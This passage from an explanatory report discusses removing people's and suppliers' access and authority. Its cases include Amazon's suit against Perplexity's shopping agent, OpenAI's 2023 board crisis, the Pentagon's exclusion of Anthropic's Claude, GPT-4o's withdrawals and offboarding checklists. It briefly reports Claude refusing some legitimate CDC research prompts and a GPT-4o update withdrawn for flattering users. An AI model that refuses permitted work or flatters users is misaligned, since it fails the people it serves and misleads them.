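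Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This would fit the appeal ruling, since an employee is a person who can "access" a computer even if the Assistant is not. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). That decision means only that those claims could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges. As of early December 2026, no court had finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

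### The right to exclude and the right to choose an agent

Amazon claims a right to exclude shopping agents because it runs the store and has to deal with what happens there. In September it also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin said shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it. In the Perplexity case, Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and that it created security risks.

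The appeal judges found the evidence for these harms weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. The judges also thought that customers might not blame Amazon for the mistakes of an agent they had chosen themselves. These findings concern this agent and this evidence, so a store with proof that an agent was leaking passwords would have a much better argument.

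Perplexity argues that the account holder should decide what software to use. Someone who may shop on Amazon by hand may also use a browser that fills in an address automatically, and Perplexity regards the Assistant as a more capable version of such a browser. EFF agrees that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Perplexity also suspects that Amazon has a commercial motive. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes a Perplexity statement that agents lack "eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site. Amazon has launched its own AI agents, so its interest in keeping others out may go beyond security.

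The dispute over labels is hard to settle with a compromise. When agents identify themselves, a store can investigate fraud and limit excessive traffic, but it can also refuse every agent except its own. Without that identification, it can't exclude even a dangerous agent.

In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says people may incur serious liability by accident if websites can turn any condition of use into a legal barrier. But he also says website operators need to keep out hostile visitors, and that Amazon had made its wishes clear. Goldman also asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. A claim for breach of contract against them would be simpler because they have agreed to Amazon's terms, though few stores want to sue their customers.

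### What a legal notice adds

A legal notice can't block a request, but it can change what happens after access is technically revoked. Once Power Ventures received the letter, it was liable for conduct it could otherwise have defended. A notice also makes it hard for a removed party to claim a misunderstanding, and it gives a reluctant colleague an easy reason to refuse to help.

Withdrawing permission did not end the conduct in any of these cases. Nosal's group borrowed a password after Korn/Ferry had cancelled their logins, Power changed its internet addresses, and Perplexity continued after repeated warnings. These cases don't show how often a notice fails, because people who obey one rarely end up in court.

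A letter costs little to send, but enforcing it can be slow and expensive. Amazon waited about four months for an injunction that never took effect. Meanwhile, any protection had to come from Amazon's own technical blocks, which its employees spent many hours building, according to the court record.

It would make sense for the kitchen-appliance company to write to the engineer and also to tell her former colleagues that she no longer has permission and that nobody may run requests for her. Some colleagues who would have helped a friend without much thought will then refuse. If the support manager sends the complaints list anyway, a court may be able to order the engineer to delete it and penalise her if she doesn't, but she will already have read it.

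## Informal authority and dependence on the removed party

On the first of June, the kitchen-appliance company's support agent starts refusing valid refund requests, as it does on the first of most months. The engineer's successor can't find the cause, and angry customers are waiting, so he phones her. She tells him to switch off the check on order dates until the next morning, and he does.

The engineer used no account. Her successor acted for the company under his own permission, and he could have ignored her advice. But he had no better idea, so in effect she decided what the agent did that day. He would probably have followed her advice even if it had been careless or had happened to suit a friend who wanted a refund.

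Her successor relied on her expertise. Other colleagues might follow her out of loyalty, because they like her or think she should still be in charge. The company might also have no choice because of technical dependence. For example, if the agent ran on a server she owned, she could stop it by unplugging the server. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would end her influence. A well-informed stranger could replace her expertise, and the company could move the agent to a new server, but neither would do much to weaken her colleagues' loyalty.

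### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a person in charge and an adviser consider several projects that look the same until somebody investigates them. The person in charge learns what every project would yield with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. What happens next depends on who has learned something:

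- If the person in charge is informed, she picks the project she likes best and can ignore the advice.
- If only the adviser is informed, he proposes the project he likes best and she approves it.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The adviser's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability

(1 − E) × e.

In the company's case, the successor is in charge and the engineer is the adviser. Suppose the engineer understands a given fault 90% of the time. The table compares successors who understand it 20% and 80% of the time.

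| Outcome | E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | E = 0.8, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The successor decides from his own knowledge | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The engineer's proposal decides | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The engineer has no permission in either column. The company can't take back what she knows, but it can cut the share of decisions she controls from 72% to 18% by training her successor.

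The formula assumes that following the advice is better for the person in charge than doing nothing. In the model, the adviser's favourite project gives her, on average, a fraction α (alpha) of the value of her own best project, and α is always greater than zero. Choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing, because at least one project would be a disaster. So if she is uninformed, she approves the proposal even though she knows that it may suit the adviser better than it suits her.

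Aghion and Tirole note that a decision-maker can withhold approval until the adviser provides evidence ruling out any proposals that would be worse than doing nothing. The engineer's successor could similarly ask her to show him why the date check fails before he switches it off. This works only if he can verify her explanation.

The model also gives a rough value for training him. Let B be the value of the best decision. Before the cost of learning, the company can expect

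E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If B is €100 and α is 0.6, the company gets €63.20 per decision when E is 0.2 and €90.80 when E is 0.8, so it should be willing to spend up to €27.60 per decision on that increase in E. If the engineer's interests matched the company's exactly (α = 1), the gain would fall to €6, so the company would have a reasonable case for phoning her instead.

Holding e at 0.9 is a simplification. In the full model, advisers put less effort into learning when they expect to be overruled, so e falls as E rises. The engineer did her learning before she left, so a constant e is reasonable for the first few months. After that, e will probably fall as her former colleagues change the agent and her knowledge goes out of date.

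Aghion and Tirole also argue that overload and urgency increase an adviser's real authority, because the person in charge has less time to investigate. Both apply on the first of the month. But their theory explains how information affects control, and it leaves out loyalty. A successor who fully understood the fault might still do what the engineer wanted because he admired her.

### Former chief executives who stay as chair

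Some of the best measurements of a predecessor's influence come from companies whose former chief executive stayed on as board chair. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2006 at computer hardware, software and electronics firms with revenues above $100 million. The predecessor was chair immediately after the handover in 51% of cases and was still chair a year later in 39%.

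The researchers followed each new chief executive for up to five years. They measured how far the firm's spending on advertising, research and administration moved from its earlier pattern, how many businesses the firm bought and sold, and how many senior executives joined and left. They estimated how these changes varied with the share of each year that the predecessor spent as chair.

Their estimates imply that spending shifted about 24% less in a year when the predecessor was chair for the whole year. Firms also sold fewer businesses and lost fewer senior executives. The predecessor's presence had no significant effect on purchases of other businesses or on the arrival of new executives. A predecessor who stayed as chair apparently made it harder for the new chief executive to remove what was already there, but not to add to it.

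Most kinds of change increased in the first year after the predecessor stepped down as chair. Firms shifted their spending more, sold more businesses, and had more executives join and leave. They also bought fewer businesses, which the researchers had not predicted. The increases suggest that the new chief executives had been putting changes off and had not come to share their predecessors' views.

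Boards that want continuity may both keep the old chief executive and discourage the new one from changing much. Among firms whose shares had done badly, 37 predecessors left completely and 15 stayed as chair for at least a year. Among those whose shares had done well, 26 left and 28 stayed. Quigley and Hambrick adjusted for earlier performance, whether the board had forced the predecessor out, and whether it had hired an outsider. They also applied a statistical correction for unmeasured causes. These adjustments make the finding more credible, but boards didn't choose at random whom to keep, so some of the difference may still reflect their preference for continuity.

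The study is also weaker evidence about informal influence than it first seems. A chair sets the board's agenda and has a say in the chief executive's pay, so these predecessors still had formal authority, though of a different kind. The researchers found no significant difference in the effect for founders, large shareholders or long-serving chief executives, who might be expected to command more loyalty. The post seems to have mattered more than the person, though 181 cases may be too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers also could not tell whether the chairs rejected proposals or the new chief executives never made them. The industries were fast-moving, and the results might not hold in slower ones.

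### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit organisation controlled OpenAI at the time, and its board had the right to dismiss him. Greg Brockman, whom the board also removed as chair, resigned that evening.

By Sunday Altman was back at the office to negotiate, and he posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge. The board appointed Emmett Shear that night, its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Three of the four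 directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The board had withdrawn Altman's formal authority. He regained that authority because other people were willing to act on his behalf and had something the company needed.

The letter is strong evidence that staff wanted him back, but weaker evidence of personal loyalty. Many employees owned shares or rights to them, and the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some people may have signed because their colleagues had. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed and said he regretted his part in it.

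Altman's own expertise seems to have mattered less than that of his staff, because the board could replace a chief executive over a weekend but not 700 people who knew how to build and run OpenAI's models. Their threat to leave for Microsoft was believable because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so they could expect to continue similar work there.

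The directors gave way because the staff could make standing by the decision more damaging than reversing it, not because Altman understood some matter better than they did. Aghion and Tirole's formula therefore doesn't describe what happened. Better-informed directors might have foreseen the staff's threat, but knowing more wouldn't have removed it.

The staff had every right to object, since employees may resign, alone or together, and the board had given them little explanation. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Helen Toner, a director who left, has since argued that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board and made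 it impossible to supervise him. Someone who thinks the staff were right can still conclude that the board had much less power to dismiss its chief executive than its formal authority implied.

### The order to stop using Claude

In a 2026 case, the removed party was a supplier, Anthropic. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025, national security staff used Claude Gov, a set of models made for them, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26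 February 2026.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase it out. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on 6 March, "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most. Counted from that date, the deadline was 2 September.

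The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after the president's order. If so, this was within the 180-day phase-out period. The Pentagon was apparently still removing Claude after that period ended. On 25 September, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a new ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems. Huamani did not estimate how much remained.

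The phase-out is the clearest sign of technical dependence in this case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out to the court that the department was barring contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The two positions are compatible, since a department may reasonably think a product too risky to keep for years but also too risky to switch off overnight. During the phase-out, though, the department had to rely on a company it had publicly declared it could not trust.

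### What Anthropic could still change

How risky that was depends on what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered. The government's original assessment relied on the company having a back door into deployed models, a claim the government later retreated from. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. Anthropic's evidence was that it couldn't directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene.

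On those facts, Anthropic passes the weaker of the two tests of removal for any copy already in place, because nothing it did afterwards could change how that copy behaved. It fails the stronger test because its earlier training still shaped every answer. Copies and training changes raise that problem for any model, including one with hidden loyalties, though nobody showed hidden loyalties here. A new version would also bring new training, so a customer that accepts updates still depends on the supplier's choices.

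The department also depended on Anthropic's expertise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model refused some of its researchers' prompts. Anthropic worked with partner companies and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice. The episode shows that a customer may need its supplier's help to get a model to do legitimate work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted another supplier.

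The government's interest in Anthropic's models looks like demand for a capable product, with little sign of loyalty to the company. In a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. By late August, according to the court, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

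### Two rulings and the present position

Two courts reached different results, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the defence procurement law that Hegseth had invoked. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier but objected to the breadth of the penalties, which included forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work.

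On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. It applied a 2018 law covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: the refused prompts and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

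The rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than they seem. The California judge considered whether Anthropic could access a model the department already had. The appeals court was worried about how Anthropic might design Claude, including what it might train Claude to refuse. A supplier that cannot access a model it has delivered can still decide how to design and train its models.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues in the department's favor that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. The concern is sensible and gives a buyer good reason to choose a different supplier, but it is a weaker reason for penalties that reach beyond the buyer's own contracts.

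As of late November 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic still applied to its own systems and to contractors' work on its behalf. The California court's permanent injunction also stands (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), and the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the request, because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

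### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

When the removed party is an AI model, users' attachment to it can be enough to bring it back. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many people had been talking to for more than a year, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users complained. Some missed its warmth and described losing a friend, while others had built their working habits around it. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

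OpenAI had full control over who could use GPT-4o, and it restored access because customers objected, not because of anything the model did. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

Attachment probably mattered more than technical dependence. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available to developers, so programs that called the model directly kept working, and the pressure came from people who used it in ChatGPT. Some of those people also depended on it in practical ways. For example, a writer who has spent months learning which prompts produce good dialogue can no longer use some of that skill when the model changes, even if the new one scores higher on every test.

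On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced a second withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, set for 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that the company had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. On a service as large as ChatGPT, 0.1% may still be hundreds of thousands of people. Many protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

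The 15 days' notice and the improved replacements may well have helped. But fewer people cared by then, and OpenAI had already seen what the protests looked like. Two withdrawals of one model aren't enough to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

Paying customers are entitled to complain about losing something they value, and OpenAI learned from their complaints what its new model lacked. But OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. A developer that trains a model to please people may unintentionally make the model harder to retire, and the users who object most strongly may include some whom the model serves badly.

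### When continued influence is useful

The company may have good reasons to keep taking the engineer's advice. Customers got their refunds on 1 June because she answered the phone. A rule against contacting her would have left her successor to experiment on a live system, where he might have disabled something more important than a date check.

It is less clear how much a predecessor's presence prevents serious mistakes. Quigley and Hambrick expected it to limit both large gains and large losses. In a follow-up analysis, firms whose former chief executive was chair made significantly smaller gains in profitability, but their losses were not significantly smaller. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and warn against overstating it. Still, it gives a board little reason to keep a predecessor as chair as a safeguard.

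They suggest instead that a board wanting the predecessor's experience might hire that person purely as a consultant for about six months. They didn't test this arrangement, but it makes sense because a consultant can answer questions without setting the agenda, and with an agreed end date nobody has to ask the predecessor to leave.

Objections from staff and users also deserve a hearing before anyone treats them as a problem to manage. If half the support team threatens to resign over the engineer's departure, the company may have dismissed the wrong person, and it would have found out through her influence on the team.

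### Reducing dependence before a departure

The company can reduce its dependence on the engineer's expertise by having her write down what she knows, but people tend to leave out whatever they find obvious. She might record how to restart the agent and forget to mention that the date check reads the month and day in the wrong order. It works better to have her successor handle the work on the first of the month while she is still employed. She watches and speaks only if he asks a question or is about to do harm, and whatever he has to ask goes into the notes. This takes both of them a day and will probably irritate a customer or two.

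Training two successors helps more than training one. If one person understands 60% of faults, the engineer's share under Aghion and Tirole's formula is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If a second person independently understands 60% too, at least one of them understands 84% of faults, and the engineer's share falls to about 14%. If both learned from the same incomplete notes, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second person adds much less. The company also has to pay two people to maintain knowledge it needs once a month.

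The usual remedy for technical dependence is a second supplier that is independent of the first. If the company bought the same model through two resellers, it would lose access through both when the developer withdrew the model. The second supplier also has to be ready to take over. Hegseth could name other vendors in February, but his department still allowed itself 180 days to replace Claude.

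A company can find out how long it would take to replace its AI model by testing the switch on a small scale. It might send 5% of customers' questions to a second model for a month, compare the answers, and note every prompt and tool that needed changing. If a full switch would take six weeks and the current supplier promises only two weeks' notice, the company faces four weeks without an AI support agent. It can then ask for longer notice, keep the second model partly in service, or plan for staff to answer customers by hand. Keeping two models in service means paying for both and testing every change twice, so a small firm might reasonably plan to fall back on staff for customer support but keep a second model for payments.

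If the company keeps the engineer on as an adviser, it can limit the role in advance. She could answer written questions from one named person until the end of September, with no access to the system and no standing invitation to meetings. Her successor would add each answer to the notes so that nobody had to ask twice. He would also record why he accepted a proposal, which makes it harder to approve one out of habit. *When an executive chair helps or hinders company performance*, by the executive recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, similarly recommends that former chief executives send former subordinates to the successor, leave the email lists and attend few management meetings. These recommendations come from interviews with chairs who regarded their own handovers as successful, so they reflect experience rather than a test of whether the measures work.

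These measures do little about loyalty to the removed person. The company can explain its decision, which OpenAI's board largely failed to do, and give people time to adjust. It can also avoid letting one person become the only reason others stay, though it is usually too late to start once that person has to leave.

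## Carrying out a removal and checking that it worked

Suppose the kitchen-appliance company could redo the engineer's departure. She gives notice in mid-February and will leave at the end of March. This time the company puts its operations director in charge of the whole removal. In TechTarget's *Residual access failures put data at risk*, the security consultant Kevin Beaver says the most important thing an organisation can do is put one person in charge. Otherwise HR handles the paperwork, IT closes the accounts, and each department expects another to deal with the rest.

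The director gives each step an owner and decides in advance what would count as evidence that it worked.

| Step | Owner | Evidence that it worked | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every route | Operations director | HR, IT, finance and suppliers have all checked the list | Accounts nobody recorded; copies at her home |
| Stop new grants | IT administrator | An attempt to create a key from her account fails | Passwords she has already lent |
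| Close accounts and cancel tokens | IT administrator | Every service refuses the old credentials | Services that show the company no logs |
| Replace shared secrets | IT administrator | The old key fails and every program works with the new one | What she copied while the old key worked |
| Close or reassign jobs | Her successor | Every remaining job has a current owner and its own credential | Work that outside firms have already accepted |
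| Review stored instructions | Support manager | A test request for a €120 refund goes to a person | Summaries with no recorded source |
| Review recent training changes | A second engineer | The model behaves as expected in tests, including after retraining | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Tell colleagues and suppliers | HR and purchasing | Suppliers confirm the new contact | Private favours |
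| Hand over her knowledge | The engineer and her successor | Her successor fixes a fault without help | Faults that have not happened yet |

Much of this format comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends a checklist that states who does each task, who verifies it and by when. CERT's checklist does not include the last column, which a busy team will be tempted to leave blank.

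### The order of the steps

The list of routes goes out of date as soon as the engineer, or a program using her permission, creates another key. Before the director completes the list, the IT administrator therefore removes her right to create credentials and share permissions, which she doesn't need to hand over her work. Staff records won't show every route, so the director also asks finance for the bills from services she bought on a company card, and asks suppliers whether she has a login to their websites. Beaver considers such outside accounts among the easiest to forget.

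On a departing administrator's last afternoon, another administrator closes her accounts and cancels her tokens together, since services may still accept a token after its owner's account has closed. He replaces the shared secrets only after that. If he changed the database key while she could still read the company's password store, she could have the new key too. Gardner and colleagues recommend that when an administrator leaves, the company change the passwords for shared accounts, test accounts, network equipment and service accounts, which programs use to log in.

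Jobs the company wants to keep have to move off her account before it is disabled, or they may stop with it. During March her successor gives each job its own credential and checks that it runs without hers. The administrator disables her account instead of deleting it, because deletion can remove files, schedules and the record of who granted what access.

The full reviews of stored instructions and training changes can wait until after her access is cut, when she can no longer edit what the reviewers are reading. The refund instruction is more urgent because it could trigger payouts that night, so the support manager sends the test request within minutes.

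HR tells staff about the departure the same afternoon. Gardner and colleagues suggest a two-sentence message that says the person has left and asks staff not to give them confidential information. It doesn't need to mention the reason. Colleagues who don't know the person has left may, in good faith, let them back into the building or answer a work question.

The handover is last in the table, but it has to start first. The engineer's notice period includes 1 March, one of the days when the support agent usually goes wrong, so her successor can deal with the fault while she is there to watch.

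### Timing the cut

The engineer resigned on good terms, so the company can reasonably leave most of her access in place until her last afternoon. If it cut everything in February, it would lose about six weeks of handover. Other staff would see this, and the next person to resign might give only the minimum notice their contract requires.

A dismissal is different, as Opexus found when it left one of the Akhter brothers connected. Cutting off both before the meeting would probably have saved its databases, but people who are cut off early may learn from a failed login that they have lost their jobs. It is better for HR to message the administrator as the meeting begins, so that the administrator can close the accounts while a manager explains the decision. The administrator also has to know if the meeting starts late.

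Sometimes the company can't wait for a meeting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time of discovering the risk, in a rule reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. NIST's explanation refers to "reliable evidence" that someone intends to cause harm or that an adversary will work through them, so a manager's dislike of an employee would not be enough.

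Even a quick removal should be kind. In IT Brew's *What to remember when offboarding an employee*, Dave Lewis of the password-software company 1Password says people losing their jobs are going through "one of the worst days of their career". According to Gardner and colleagues, a respectful departure can also make a former employee less likely to return and commit workplace violence. They argue that people who feel supported at work are less likely to harm their employer. Their evidence includes a study in which three researchers read public accounts of insider incidents and rated how well supported, engaged and connected each person had been. The results suggest that feeling unsupported matters most, but the raters knew that every case had ended in harm, so the study is weak evidence that feeling unsupported causes people to do harm.

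### What the standards require

NIST's main catalogue of security rules, SP 800-53, applies to US federal agencies, and many other organisations adopt it. It calls each rule a control. The one on departures, PS-4, has five parts, which myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination* reproduces. When somebody's employment ends, the organisation must:

- disable their access within a period it has set;
- revoke their credentials;
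- hold an exit interview that covers security;
- recover security-related property;
- keep its own access to the information and systems they controlled.

The time allowed for disabling access varies widely. The same page gives one hour for cloud services at several US Defense Department security levels. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* allows 72 hours unless a supervisor or HR directs otherwise. Even one hour would have been too long for Opexus. In 72 hours, an AI agent running on a former employee's account could make about 2.6 million requests at ten a second.

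PS-4 applies only when somebody leaves, whereas AC-2, the account management control, applies for as long as an account exists. According to STIGViewer's *Account Management*, AC-2 requires organisations to assign account managers, specify who may use each account and monitor its use. Open Security Architecture notes that account management must also fit the organisation's procedures for departures and transfers. For higher-risk systems, csf.tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts* sets out an additional requirement to disable accounts that have expired, violated policy, are no longer linked to a user or have gone unused for a set time.

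NIST (2025) issued the current release of SP 800-53, 5.2.0, in August 2025, mainly to improve the security of software updates. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* still listed it as the latest release a year later. Neither AC-2 nor PS-4 mentions AI agents. PS-4 applies when a person's employment ends, so retiring the company's support agent would not trigger it. AC-2 would still apply to the agent's accounts because it covers service accounts.

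OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, comes closer. It ranks improper offboarding first in its 2025 list of risks from "non-human identities", such as service accounts and access keys. GitHub's *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025) contains the revised entry, which describes three situations:

- an application closes but its account stays active;
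- an account's owner leaves and nobody takes it over;
- somebody who has seen an account's credentials leaves, and nobody changes them.

A company can easily miss the last situation if it looks only for accounts that the engineer owned. OWASP recommends reviewing every non-human identity associated with a departing employee and removing any the organisation no longer needs. For the rest, it recommends assigning a new owner and changing any credentials the employee could use. Assigning a new owner is not enough by itself. In one of OWASP's examples, a team takes over a critical application without realising that it relies on an access key, and the key stays active unnoticed. OWASP's entry doesn't name AI agents, but the Cloud Security Alliance's introduction to the list counts them among non-human identities.

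NIST's 2026 work names AI agents but does not yet require anything. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents. They ask the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They also suggest SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity in every system where it has one. The project's first stage would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (November 2026).

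Until NIST finishes that work, the company can use the same offboarding checklist for its own agents as for its staff, as Lewis recommends. Someone has to find each agent's credentials, jobs and stored records.

### Trying the old credentials

The administrator runs each test before he revokes access, when it should succeed, and again from five past five, when it should fail. Without the first run, a refusal proves little, because the test might have failed anyway if he had mistyped the key or the service was down. The request should be harmless, such as reading an invented customer's record, in case it still goes through after access is revoked.

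He also repeats the tests after the longest delay any service allows. If tokens last an hour and a service saves its last answer for a minute, the service may accept a token at 5:05 and refuse the same token at 6:02. He should record the early acceptance as a delay and test again at 6:15.

Testing only a sample of credentials is risky. Suppose the engineer had 60 credentials and the company failed to revoke one. If the administrator tries 20 at random, he has only a one-in-three chance of finding it. A program can try all 60 in a few seconds if somebody has listed them, but it will miss any credential that isn't on the list.

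The administrator can test the shared keys himself because he has copies, but he shouldn't know the engineer's personal password, so he can create a dummy account with the same permissions, put it through the same removal and try to log in. This tests the procedure but could miss a mistake made on the engineer's account, so he also checks that account's status at each service. He should ask a supplier before trying an old key on its system, because an unexplained attempt with a cancelled key looks like theft and may be unlawful.

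### Reading the logs

A logged refusal is good evidence that a service performed the check, but an empty log may mean only that nobody has tried. The administrator therefore looks first for the refusals from his own tests. If they don't appear, the engineer's attempts probably wouldn't be logged either.

Shane Barney of Keeper Security, another password-software company, told IT Brew that a company shouldn't see any login attempts on a removed account. Any attempt deserves attention, especially if it succeeds, but some will be innocent. For example, the engineer's phone might keep trying to fetch her work email with a saved password.

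The old database key needs its own alert. Several programs used it, so attempts to use it may not appear under her name. If an attempt fails at two every morning, the likely cause is a scheduled job that nobody updated. Attempts at irregular times from an unfamiliar network would be more worrying.

The company should also look back at what happened before she left. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity on either side of a departure, and 90 days if the data exists. They mention email in particular, in case someone sent company files to a personal address or a competitor. This monitoring affects people who have done nothing wrong, and privacy law may limit how long the company can keep the data.

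Even a 90-day review can end too soon. In one of Gardner and colleagues' cases, a dismissed IT director used an old administrative account about a month later to delete roughly 1,000 files from his employer's web server. In another, a systems administrator who had resigned waited six months, then used a company email account that still worked to tell 5,600 customers about a security flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and it went out of business soon afterwards. A 30-day review might have ended just before the first attack, and a 90-day review would have missed the second. But both men used accounts that their employers had never disabled, so testing every account on their last day would have exposed the problem. Alerts on disabled accounts cost almost nothing, so a company can leave them on indefinitely.

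Some suppliers won't provide a log or allow a test. If the logistics firm replies only that it has "updated its records", the director writes "unknown" beside its name, as in Zhu and Wang's three-valued scheme, and notes who will ask again and when. Meanwhile the company can reduce the risk by asking the firm to confirm large orders by phone with the new contact.

### Which steps researchers have tested

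Experiments support several of the technical measures. Filtering out revoked records prevented every unsafe action in Shen and colleagues' main experiment, and checking each action before it took effect blocked late actions in Khan's tests. The researchers tested software under conditions they had set up, so their results don't show how much harm these measures would prevent after real departures.

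The organisational steps rest mostly on expert judgement. CERT's collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, all of which led to a conviction or a finding of liability, is good evidence that forgotten accounts cause damage. But it can't show how much a checklist reduces the risk, because it leaves out companies that skipped the checklist and had no incident, and companies where nobody caught the culprit.

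The weakness dates back to at least 2005, when CERT's Dawn Cappelli said in ESJ's *Best Practices Defending Against Insider Attacks* that many organisations failed to disable access at all, while others missed a single gap that an insider then found. More recently, IT Brew cited a report by the software vendor Augmentt in which 44% of former employees could still log in to company systems. Augmentt has an interest in a high figure, and the figure doesn't show how many former employees did harm. A company can justify closing a former employee's account without a controlled trial, but a trial would help it decide how much to spend on the later steps.

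### Cutting off people who still need access

A more thorough removal is more likely to break something. Suppose the accounts software logs in with a key that the engineer created under her own name. Cancelling the key protects the company from her, but it also stops the software from sending invoices. The administrator can search several months of logs for programs that use her credentials, but a program that runs once a year may not appear in them.

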